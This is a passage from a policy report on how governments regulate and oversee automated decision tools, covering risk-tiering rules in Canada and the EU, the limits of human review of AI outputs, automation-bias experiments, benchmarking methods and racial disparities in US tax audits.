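Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration, introduced its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, whether or not the technology's output is a principal basis for that decision. Simple rule-based software counts, so the directive would have covered a system like Robodebt in Canada.

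Before putting a system into use, a department answers a questionnaire on topics including the people affected, the data, the kind of decision and how easy the decision is to reverse. The answers produce a risk score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. A second set of questions covers what the department has done to reduce the risk. If the department earns at least 80% of the points on that set, its risk score falls by 15%. The final score places the system at one of four levels, and the department must publish the assessment.

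| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Up to 25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely effects | Slight and brief | Moderate and short-term | Serious and hard to reverse | Very serious and irreversible |
| Expert review | Not required | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A person | A person |
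| Backup plan | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

People affected are also entitled to an explanation and to information about how to challenge the decision, in more detail at the higher levels.

A score leaves less room for argument than a phrase, and outsiders can read the answers behind it and dispute them. But the department still supplies those answers, and small differences near a boundary between levels have large effects. Suppose the invented inspectorate's licensing tool scores 58%, which is Level III. With good enough mitigation, the score drops to about 49%, which is Level II, and the system may then refuse licences without a person making the decision. It's odd that a department can remove one safeguard, the official's decision, by adding others.

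### The European Union lists the uses

The EU's 2024 AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. For public bodies, these include deciding who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. The list also covers many uses in policing, migration and the courts. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but never if it profiles people. The Dutch childcare benefits model would probably have been on the list, and it could not have been exempt because it scored individual applicants.

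A public authority that uses a high-risk system will have to do the following:

- assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, including who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will work, and send the results to a supervisory authority (systems in critical infrastructure are exempt);
- register its use in an EU database, where entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public;
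- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, using a system whose design helps them stay alert to automation bias;
- tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them, with exceptions for some law enforcement.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments made in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. So there is no compliance record yet. The Act's bans, including one on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

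The list covers much more of the work of benefits offices and police forces than of inspectorates. It doesn't include ranking workshops and kitchens for inspection or deciding ordinary business licences. The Act's preamble also says that administrative work by tax and customs authorities does not count as law enforcement for this purpose. The high-risk rules would therefore not apply to much of what this report's invented inspectorate does with AI, even if it went badly.

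### Guidance written for regulators

Two other documents deal with regulators' work directly, and neither is binding. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (Recommendation 2024-5) in 2024. ACUS recommends that agencies train the staff who rely on such tools, consult the people affected, provide a way to complain, and consider whether a tool could reveal trade secrets. When an agency notifies a firm of an action against it, the agency should say whether an algorithmic tool provided "a meaningful basis" for that action. Agencies should also list on their websites the tools they meaningfully use in enforcement and the sources of those tools' data.

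"Meaningful" is a lower bar than "principal", and it suits inspections better because a score often starts an investigation in which officials gather the evidence themselves. An agency can tell a firm that a tool was involved without explaining how the tool works, which should reduce the risk that firms learn how to avoid a high score. ACUS also makes the notice subject to existing legal requirements.

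The guidance that New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation issued in May 2026 is more practical. It is written for the leaders of regulatory bodies and starts with the condition of the agency, because AI will make errors harder to trace and easier to multiply if delegations are unclear and records are poor. The Ministry warns that decisions can gradually become automated without anyone choosing this. Its main rule is that authorised people must make any decision that affects rights, obligations or public trust. They should be able to defend the decision independently of what the AI suggested, and the agency should periodically check how its reviewers are engaging with the tool.

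The Ministry recommends starting with small pilots that an agency can stop without disrupting its core work, on tasks where errors are easy to spot. It considers ending a failed pilot a success of the process. This caution makes sense because 67% of public servants had never tried AI for work, according to a 2025 census. The Ministry also asks regulators to treat data about Māori people, land and culture as taonga (treasured), and to engage early with affected Māori groups.

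The guidance ends with a checklist of two dozen items, and a leader who can't answer yes to every one should pause. The items include whether the agency could explain the output in plain language to a minister, a court or the regulated party, whether it can roll the system back, and whether someone could reconstruct the path to a decision from the records. These are good questions, and a small agency could work through them in an afternoon. The guidance is less convincing where it names sorting applications by risk as a suitable low-risk use, because an application sorted to the bottom may wait for months or get a quicker and more careless reading.

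### Who can make an agency comply?

OMB can ask agencies for their documentation and hold reviews, but M-25-21 sets no penalty for agencies that ignore it. The memorandum also says that it creates no rights for the public, so an operator who loses a licence because of an untested tool can't sue over the missing test alone. Other laws may help the operator, and inspectors general and courts have their own powers. Enforcement is also awkward for OMB because the same memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles.

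Agencies don't always comply with statutory duties either. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy assessment before a new system handles personal data. Mackler reports that the US immigration service nevertheless expanded nationwide a tool that flags asylum applications before anyone had approved its assessment. Mackler proposes that agencies suspend any system without a completed and published assessment. This would need no new legislation, and outsiders could easily see whether an agency had complied.

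Canada's directive is also an internal policy, enforced mainly by the Treasury Board. Its advantage is that departments need outside approval before they start using the highest-risk systems. The EU's duties should be the strongest once they apply. People will be able to complain to a supervisory authority and, for many listed uses, demand an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. But each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a ministry might be fined in one country but not in another.

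No one enforces New Zealand's checklist, but people can complain to the Ombudsman if an agency refuses to give reasons under the Official Information Act. In the United States, ICE's 42 tools became public only after a lawsuit over public records. These cases suggest that agencies are more likely to comply with a duty when someone outside the agency can detect a breach and has a legal right to pursue it. Most of M-25-21's safeguards don't yet meet either condition, because the agency both runs the tests and reviews the results.

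## Does a human reviewer catch the system's mistakes?

Nearly all of these rules rely on a person to stop a bad output before it takes effect. The wording differs between Canada's directive, the EU's Act and OPM's hiring guidance, but human review protects an operator from wrongly losing a licence only if the official notices the system's error and acts on it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, treats the overseer as a safety layer that should prevent bad outcomes. This works only if the errors are detectable, the overseer is able to identify them, and the overseer has an effective way to intervene. An official who sees only the tool's summary of a licence file can't detect that the summary leaves out a failed gas test. An official who reads the whole file may not know enough about gas safety to see the problem, or may see it but have no time to reopen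 the case.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them depend on people overseeing algorithms well, when the evidence suggests that people defer to bad advice and override good advice. He says the policies therefore make faulty tools look safe and let agencies and vendors escape blame when the tools do harm. He proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of review works, and get public approval, before they adopt a tool.

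Human review has uses besides catching mistakes, such as giving the person affected somebody to argue with. That alone might justify keeping a reviewer who catches few errors, but the agency shouldn't then count on the reviewer for accuracy.

### What review does to 10,000 decisions

Suppose the invented inspectorate's licensing tool is less accurate than the one imagined earlier, and gives the wrong recommendation on 500 of its 10,000 files, or 5%. Officials review every file and correct 60% of the errors, which leaves 200. They also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which adds 95, so 295 decisions end up wrong.

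Suppose the tool makes E errors in N decisions. If reviewers catch a share c of those errors and wrongly overturn a share f of the correct outputs, the number of wrong decisions after review is E(1 − c) + (N − E)f. In the table, f stays at 1% and c varies.

| Catch rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| 80% | 100 | 95 | 195 |
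| 60% | 200 | 95 | 295 |
| 40% | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| 20% | 400 | 95 | 495 |
| 0% | 500 | 95 | 595 |

Without reviewers, 500 of the 10,000 decisions would be wrong. If reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions, review helps only when they catch more than 19% of the errors. At 20%, the inspectorate would pay officials to read all 10,000 files and end up with five fewer wrong decisions. The rate of wrongful overturning matters just as much. If it were 3%, reviewers who catch 60% of errors would still leave 485 wrong decisions.

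Human review helps less as the tool improves. The tool imagined earlier was right 98% of the time and made 200 errors, which the same reviewers would reduce only to 178. With the 99.5% tool, they would increase the number of wrong decisions from 50 to about 120, because they would have few errors to catch and nearly 10,000 correct outputs they could wrongly overturn. Real reviewers might learn to overturn less often as a tool gets better, but they would probably also read less carefully.

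All mistakes count equally in these totals. An inspectorate might well accept several needless refusals, which operators can appeal, to stop one dangerous plant from opening.

Agencies planning for human review often have to guess what share of mistakes reviewers will catch. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation based on the US food-benefit programme, assumes that staff who examine a correctly flagged error will fix it 80% of the time, and also tests rates of 60% and 100%. The actual rate depends heavily on who is reviewing and what they are looking at.

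### What the experiments found

Automation bias is real, but its size varies widely between experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online gig workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none.

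Experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in the Netherlands support the same conclusion. Participants judged a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second, with 904 people, confirmed this. It also found that participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

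The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last or hold elsewhere. Selective adherence is hard for an agency to notice, because a reviewer can override the system at a normal rate and still use the overrides mostly to help one group.

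In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, while cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. These low rates cover only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong information from the system. The experiment did not test how often people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, which is the more likely mistake for an inspector whose tool has put a dangerous site at the bottom of the list.

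The most worrying result comes from people who do similar work for a living. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits 45 multiple-choice questions about food-benefit rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers scripted the suggestions so they could set the chatbot's overall accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

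On average, even the poor chatbots helped. The best ones, with at least 96% of suggestions correct, raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. But when a particular suggestion was wrong, accuracy on that question fell by about 18 points from a baseline of 38%. On easy questions, which most of the control group answered correctly, it fell by about two-thirds. (Only four easy questions went into that comparison, so the exact figure is shaky.)

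Caseworkers given a wrong suggestion reached the right answer only about a fifth of the time. If the inspectorate's officials caught errors at that rate, its reviews would achieve little. The comparison is harsh because the questions covered parts of the rules known to cause trouble and the caseworkers could not look anything up. Licensing officials who specialise in one set of rules and have the file in front of them ought to do better.

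The same caseworkers also ignored good advice, getting only 65% of hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. This seems to be because they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The correlation between the chatbot's accuracy and their estimates of it was 0.04, which is practically zero. They reported following the chatbot roughly 70% of the time, and their agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. Telling such reviewers to be more sceptical would make them reject more correct answers as well as more errors.

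Liking a tool isn't evidence that it helps, either. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a trial at Colorado's labour department with eight officials who decide unemployment claims. The tool suggested points to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant or employer, which the officials could edit. Each official worked on past claims with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, in random order. Six quality reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones had been produced with the tool.

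All eight officials called the tool useful, but it saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality. Questionnaires written by the tool alone beat those the department had sent in the past in 54% of comparisons, lost in 31% and tied in the rest. Questionnaires that the officials wrote without the tool also beat the past ones, perhaps because these officials were unusually skilled or had more time than usual. Without a control group, the department could easily have credited the tool with an improvement that came from giving people time to think. Two officials who said the tool often gave them new ideas did write better questionnaires with it, so it may help weaker staff catch up.

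None of these experiments gives an agency a catch rate it can plan with, so an agency has to measure how often its own reviewers catch mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of the empirical work uses artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their real jobs. Green is right that a requirement for human review proves nothing about accuracy, but his claim that people can't do the job seems too sweeping, given the results from civil servants in the Netherlands and Michigan's lower error rate where staff were involved.

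### Measuring reviewers and helping them

The most direct way for an agency to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes is to plant known errors among real cases. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

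If the inspectorate's officials had those rates and overturned every output they objected to, 1,230 decisions would be wrong, more than twice as many as with the tool alone. Rating a lesson is less clear-cut than checking a licence file, so this figure is a reason to measure false alarms rather than a forecast.

Planted errors show only how well reviewers find the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms and says nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. An agency that plants errors to test its reviewers has the same difficulty, and must also make sure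 that no operator receives a decision based on a planted error.

Planted errors also give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If officials catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to judge the review process as a whole. But if ten officials each reviewed ten of those errors, the margin for any one official is about 30 percentage points either way, which is far too wide to justify disciplining or promoting anyone.

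The override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers reject, is easy to collect. A rate near zero over thousands of cases is a warning that officials may be signing without reading, although it could also mean that the tool is very good. A higher rate is weak evidence by itself that reviewers are catching mistakes. The officials in the example overturn 395 recommendations, or about 4%. Someone who overturned 395 at random would have the same override rate but catch only about 20 of the 500 errors and leave more than 850 decisions wrong.

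Random rechecks measure how many decisions are still wrong after review, which is what ultimately matters. A second official decides a random sample of finished cases afresh, without seeing the tool's output or the first official's decision. Unemployment agencies already do something similar. Magesh and colleagues note that federal and state quality teams review a random sample of eligibility decisions every quarter. With 295 wrong decisions in 10,000, a sample of 200 would contain about six, too few to tell whether the error rate was rising or falling. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 30, but at an hour a file, rechecking them all would take one official more than half a year. The second official makes mistakes too, so some disagreements will need a third opinion.

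A sample used to check whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes has to include cases that no reviewer saw. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, observes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on how competent the reviewers are. If the tool refers only low-confidence cases, officials never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

Requiring officials to write reasons for their decisions makes them engage with the file and leaves a record for an appeal. But people can write a plausible reason for nearly any decision, and a generative tool can write one faster. Agencies should also avoid requiring reasons only when officials disagree with the tool, because that makes agreeing easier.

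Having officials judge a case before they see the output protects them from being swayed by it. The experts in the teaching-video test changed their own ratings in only 17% of cases where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong. They therefore seldom took the AI's advice, even when it was good. The method also saves little labour, since the official has to decide every case from scratch. The inspectorate could spare the staff time to use it on a few hundred randomly chosen files, and send a file to someone else whenever the official and the tool disagreed.

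A better display may not help reviewers catch many more mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of AI agents using a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Choosing reviewers by their experience is also unreliable. Years in the job barely predicted how well Gosciak's caseworkers did, and *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people's attitudes to AI predicted their success at checking its suggestions better than demographic factors did.

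A more basic safeguard is to limit caseloads so that reviewers have time to read. Green says in Hindi (2025), *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule". The inspectorate would need six officials for this work at an hour a file, but only about half an official at five minutes a file. Jordan Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that an agency should use no more AI output than its staff can check. This is the right principle, but it conflicts with the reason most agencies buy the tools. A cap also guarantees only that officials have enough time, and they may still use it badly.

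### When there are too few people to review

The US Transportation Department's plan for writing rules with Gemini is a good test of Ascher's principle. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. According to ProPublica, the presenter at the December demonstration was not very concerned about hallucinations and expected staff to catch them. One employee understood that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". By then, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

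The department did not answer ProPublica's questions, but it could argue that federal rules can take years to write and that people may be hurt while a safety rule is delayed. Much of the text that introduces a rule is routine, and the presenter called it "word salad". Junior staff have long written imperfect drafts for senior staff to correct, and a proposed rule still has to go through White House review and public comment. Some of the academics ProPublica consulted thought AI could save time as a closely supervised research assistant.

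Proofreading is a poor check on a draft like this because the most serious fault may be an omission. Even a tired lawyer can correct a wrong date, but only one who knows pipelines well enough to have written the rule would notice that it leaves out a certain type of valve. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking".

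Ascher suggests not using AI output where checking it would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check whether a draft rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to confirm that it fits every relevant one. He concludes that plans to automate the vast majority of a rulemaking task deserve extreme scepticism. That seems right for the substance of a safety rule but too strict for routine background text, which staff can check line by line.

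Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rojas would still restrict AI agents by giving them minimal privileges and a minimal role, keeping them inside a well-protected network and monitoring them continuously. The agents would do the work and then report back. He also called for more regulation of AI.

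Rojas is at least candid, and the arithmetic above partly supports him, since an overworked reviewer who catches 15% of errors does more harm than good. His safeguards suit the security work he was describing. Restricting an agent's privileges can stop it from deleting a database or reading files it shouldn't, but not from wrongly refusing a farmer's claim if the agency has allowed it to refuse claims. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to handing a child a gun, and said that whoever does so is "still responsible for the consequences".

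An agency that is short of reviewers can still choose which decisions they check. Suppose the inspectorate can spare 2,000 hours a year for licence files. Spread evenly, that is 12 minutes a file, which is enough to skim it. If the tool recommends refusing 1,500 applications, officials could instead spend an hour on each of those and an hour on each of 500 randomly chosen approvals, to estimate how many unsafe sites were getting through. The other 8,000 approvals would then be automated decisions, and the inspectorate would have to describe them as automated and meet whatever rules apply to such decisions.

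## How can an agency test whether its tool works and treats people fairly?

Rechecking finished licence files shows how many decisions are still wrong after review. It doesn't show whether officials would have done better without the tool, or what a ranking tool misses at sites nobody visits. An agency has to design tests for these questions, and should start before the tool affects anyone.

### Testing in stages

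The cheapest test uses past cases that the developers kept out of the training data. If they train the inspectorate's licensing tool on files from 2020 to 2024, they should test it on files from 2025, because it will be used on files that arrive later. Picking the test files at random from all six years would make the test too easy. Renewals from the same operator would end up in both the training and test sets, and the tool could score well by recognising operators instead of judging files.

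A single accuracy figure from this test means little. If 5% of sites have a serious breach, a tool that passes every site is 95% accurate but misses every breach, so the agency should count missed breaches and false alarms separately. Officials also made mistakes in the old decisions, so a tool that matches 95% of those decisions may have learned to repeat the mistakes. The agency gets a better standard to test against if experienced officials decide a few hundred of the old files afresh.

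The next step is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live cases while staff work as usual and don't see its output. This can catch faults that don't appear in clean historical data, such as the broken data import at Michigan's unemployment agency. When the tool and the official disagree, a third person decides which was right. That person should also check some cases where the two agree, because both can be wrong. A silent trial can't show how officials will behave once they see the recommendations.

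To measure a tool's effect, the agency needs to release it in stages, and it should choose the first few offices at random. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) describes how the US Social Security Administration, to evaluate a new way of grouping similar cases, compared branches that had volunteered to use it with branches that had refused. The volunteers may have had keener managers, so the comparison couldn't isolate the method's effect.

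Before each stage, the agency should write down what result would make it stop. Otherwise, people who have spent two years on a tool will find it easy to call an 8% error rate promising. Karanicolas criticises existing rules for lacking clear performance standards and wants agencies to be willing to retire systems that perform poorly.

Testing continues after release because the cases a tool handles can change over time, which is known as drift. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) gives an example from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. People who claim a tax credit early in the filing season differ from those who claim it late, but the IRS used to take a fixed number of cases even as the mix of claims changed. It now adjusts the number during the season. GAO found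 that the IRS had not updated some of its risk scores since 2001.

Some checks for drift take little work. The inspectorate can monitor whether incoming files still resemble the training files, and whether inspectors still find breaches at the sites the tool picks. Suppose they visit 300 of those sites a month and find a serious breach at 30% of them. Chance alone will move the monthly figure between about 25% and 35%, so a drop to 27% could easily be chance, but a drop to 22% deserves an investigation. Drift can also occur while the figure stays steady. If a dangerous new solvent spreads through workshops that the tool ranks as safe, inspectors will keep finding the usual breaches at the sites it picks, while the tool misses the new danger.

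### Keeping some cases for people

Once every official uses a tool, the agency has no decisions made without it to use for comparison. Engstrom and Ho propose prospective benchmarking, in which an agency adopting a tool sends a random set of cases through ordinary human review and compares the results. The inspectorate could apply this to its licensing work as follows.

1. As the year's 10,000 files arrive, the inspectorate picks 2,000 by lot, and officials decide these without the tool.
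2. Officials decide the other 8,000 with the tool.
3. A separate team decides afresh all 2,000 files from the first group and 2,000 random files from the second, without knowing which group a file came from.
4. The inspectorate compares the two groups' error rates, the time officials spent, and the results for different kinds of applicant.

Suppose officials are wrong on 5% of files without the tool and 3% with it. With 2,000 rechecked files in each group, the margin of error on that two-point difference is about 1.2 points, so the improvement is probably real. At an hour a file, those 4,000 rechecks would occupy more than two officials for a year. With 500 files in each group, the work would take a quarter of the time, but the margin would be 2.4 points, so the inspectorate could detect only larger effects and couldn't tell whether this tool had helped.

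The comparison can also reveal automation bias, if officials who see the tool's output repeat its mistakes and officials who don't see it avoid them. It provides fresh cases for updating a model that has drifted. It gives the agency a standard to hold a contractor to, even when the contractor won't explain how the software works. An impact assessment offers none of this, because whoever writes it has to predict the tool's effects before anyone has used it.

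Engstrom and Ho warn that officials who have worked with a tool for years may look only for the problems it flags, even when they work without it. The two groups will then agree even if the tool misses problems. They would therefore include people with long experience from before the tool on the benchmarking team. They also warn that officials who fear for their jobs might work unusually hard on the benchmark cases, while those who like the tool might put in less effort. Reviewing cases in teams makes it harder to skew the results in either way. If the tool is good, applicants whose files are reviewed without it lose out, which is a reason to shrink the comparison group as evidence builds up, but not to abolish it.

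They leave open how often to benchmark, how many cases to hold out, and who decides to withdraw a tool that fails. They also doubt that agencies will benchmark their tools unprompted, since an agency has more reason to advertise a success than to look for a failure. The IRS seems to be an example. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the IRS let a model take over the first sorting of individual tax returns. Managers said this freed 14 staff for audits that could bring in about $26 million a year. But the IRS had no process for checking whether its AI models did better than the methods they replaced. It agreed to set up a measurement plan, subject to staffing.

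### Why enforcement records mislead

Benchmarking a tool against inspectors' own judgement works less well when the tool chooses whom to inspect. Whether the tool or an inspector picks the sites, the agency learns nothing about the ones left out, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. The comparison can therefore show which method finds more problems, but not which problems both miss.

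A tool that learns from such records can also make an old bias worse. Suppose exactly 10% of sites are in breach in each of two districts. Inspectors have found six breaches in 60 visits to the north and four in 40 visits to the south. If the tool sends each year's 100 visits to the district with more recorded breaches, it will choose the north, and inspectors will find ten more breaches there each year. The record will stand at 16 to four after one year and 26 to four after two. The north will then look far more dangerous than the south, even though the inspections were honest, the breaches were real and the districts are identical.

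Using breaches per visit instead of total breaches would fix this simple case, but it wouldn't help with kinds of site that inspectors have rarely visited. Engstrom and Ho mention a partial remedy from research on predictive policing: adding a new arrest to the training data only if the model had not predicted it. They also worry that tools at the US Securities and Exchange Commission could keep investigators focused on past kinds of misconduct while sophisticated firms find new ways round the law.

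The IRS took another approach with some models, training them only on current tax returns to look for unusual patterns without relying on past audits. This avoids carrying over old audit habits, but an unusual return may be lawful. The IRS therefore still has to check the models against audit results, as the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) recommended.

The IRS judges its selection methods largely by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed. A low rate is good for honest taxpayers, who are spared pointless audits. But like the records, the rate leaves out returns the IRS never audited, and an agency can lower it by auditing only the most obvious cases.

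### What 400 random inspections reveal

An agency can find out what its tool misses by checking a random audit sample of the cases the tool did not pick. In this example, the tool chooses 3,600 of the inspectorate's 4,000 inspections a year. The inspectorate picks the other 400 at random from the 96,400 remaining sites, and inspectors find serious breaches at 17 of those 400.

With x breaches in a sample of n sites drawn from N, the estimated number of breaches among all N is

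N × x/n = 96,400 × 17/400 ≈ 4,100.

Writing p for x/n, here 4.25%, the 95% interval is approximately

N × (p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)) ≈ 4,100 ± 1,900,

or roughly 2,200 to 6,000. This textbook formula is a little crude when the count is as small as 17. A better one, the Wilson interval, gives about 2,600 to 6,500. Either way, the tool is missing thousands of serious breaches.

Suppose inspections of the tool's 3,600 picks found 1,080 serious breaches, a rate of 30%. That is about seven times the rate for random visits to the remaining sites, and in that sense the tool is excellent. Yet it finds only about a fifth of all serious breaches. The inspectorate could not have learned this from the tool's picks alone, however many it made.

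Inspecting a random sample means finding fewer serious breaches that year. The 400 sites that came next in the tool's ranking were less likely to have one than the first 3,600, but perhaps 20% of them did, so inspectors would have found about 80 breaches there. They found only 17 at the random sites, which left about 63 more undiscovered, including some that could injure people. I think the inspectorate should still use the sample, because the 17 breaches also show where to look next. If nine of them are at small kitchens that opened within the past year, the tool needs retraining, which can help inspectors find more breaches every year.

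The precision of the estimate depends on the sample size. With 100 random sites and the same breach rate, the interval would run from about 300 to 7,900, which is nearly useless. With 1,600, it would narrow to about 3,100 to 5,050, but inspectors would leave far more known risks unchecked. Even if the 400 visits had found no serious breaches, there could still be about 700 among the unpicked sites.

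Random inspections also miss things. The IRS runs thousands of intensive random audits a year for research. GAO reports that when the IRS adjusts for what its examiners failed to detect, its estimate of the tax that individuals underreport each year rises from $145 billion to $278 billion. If the inspectorate's officers notice only 80% of the serious breaches in front of them, the estimate of 4,100 rises to about 5,100.

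The IRS has also piloted AI to choose which returns go into its research sample, and FedScoop reports that the agency had not finished documenting the models. This method can be sound if every return has a known chance of selection. Otherwise, the agency would be checking one model against a sample skewed by another.

### Racial disparity in US tax audits

Random audits also let researchers find out why the IRS audits some groups more than others. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, some 780,000 ordinary audits, and nearly 72,000 random ones from 2010 to 2014. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't collect data on race or use race to select returns.

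Because nobody had recorded the taxpayers' race, the researchers used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability, b, that each person was Black. They measured the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method weights each return by b, so that an audit of someone with a probability of 80% counts as 0.8 of an audit of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of an audit of a non-Black taxpayer. The second fits a straight line relating b to the chance of an audit and uses the line's slope as the measure of the gap.

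The weighted estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same b. The estimate from the line is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher b are audited more often, perhaps because they are poorer. Both conditions held when the researchers checked them against North Carolina voter records, in which people state their own race. The true gap should therefore lie between the weighted estimate of 0.81 percentage points and the line's estimate of 1.34, which is large given that the IRS audits only about 0.5% of all returns.

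Most of the gap arose among claimants of the earned income tax credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but faced 43% of the audits of the credit, according to ABC News' *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers*. To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit, using randomly audited claimants whose true tax position they knew. Each simulation audited the same share of claimants as the IRS did.

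| How claimants are ranked for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial disparity depended on what the model was designed to find. The IRS's main selection program looked for overclaimed credits. A model with that target mostly finds people who claimed a child they weren't entitled to claim, an error more common on Black taxpayers' returns, partly because an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child. If a model looks for all underreported tax instead, it mostly finds people who hide business income, and the worst offenders among them are disproportionately not Black.

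No ranking in the table treats the groups equally, so the study doesn't identify a neutral option that the IRS could have used. IRS officials have said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their background. The actual system didn't meet that standard either, because Black claimants faced more audits at every level of underreported tax.

Changing the target to total underreporting would also raise costs nearly tenfold if the IRS audited the same number of claimants. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the agency about $370, while other EITC audits cost about $23 because most can be done by post. A tight budget is a real reason to prefer the cheaper audits, but it doesn't account for the burden on families, who often wait for a refund until the audit ends. The researchers also couldn't publish the IRS's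 confidential selection rules, so their account of the cause rests partly on the close match between their simulation and the IRS's results.

The IRS accepted the general findings. In a letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) promised fewer audits of tax credits by mail, a change in how its risk scores use information about where children live, and pilots of two new selection methods. In *Prepared Remarks*, Werfel (2023), then head of the agency, added that the IRS would use estimates of race only to study results, never to choose whom to audit. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), EITC audits started by the main division fell 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521.

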